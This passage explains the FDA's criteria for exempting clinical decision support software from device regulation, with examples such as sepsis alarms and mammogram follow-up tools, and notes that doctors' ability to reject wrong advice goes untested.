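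Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exclusion. It must not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from the kind of medical information that doctors normally discuss, and it must support a health professional's decision without directing it. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

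To meet this last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs about a patient, why that information is relevant and how good it has to be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
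- relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the data

The guidance is not binding, and developers can use another approach if it meets the legal test. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion however good its explanations are, because the user is unlikely to have time to review them. One of the FDA's examples is software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. A policy like the AI Clinician, which recommends specific doses for patients with sepsis, would very probably also fail. Software that fails can still be legal, but it remains a medical device under the FDA's oversight.

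Two of the FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. Software that ranks cancer drugs can pass if it gives doctors the full reports of the studies it relies on and identifies which of those studies best match the patient. In the other example, developers trained software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because it does not clearly show doctors what information it uses, how the cases were distributed among the sites, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

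These requirements would help a doctor notice some model errors, such as a missing fact about the patient or a study population unlike the doctor's own patients. But the test concerns what the software is intended to let doctors review, not how often they catch its mistakes. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it does not ask them to show that doctors reject wrong advice. A developer could check whether doctors do so by including deliberately unsafe recommendations in a simulation, as researchers did with the 38 intensive-care physicians.
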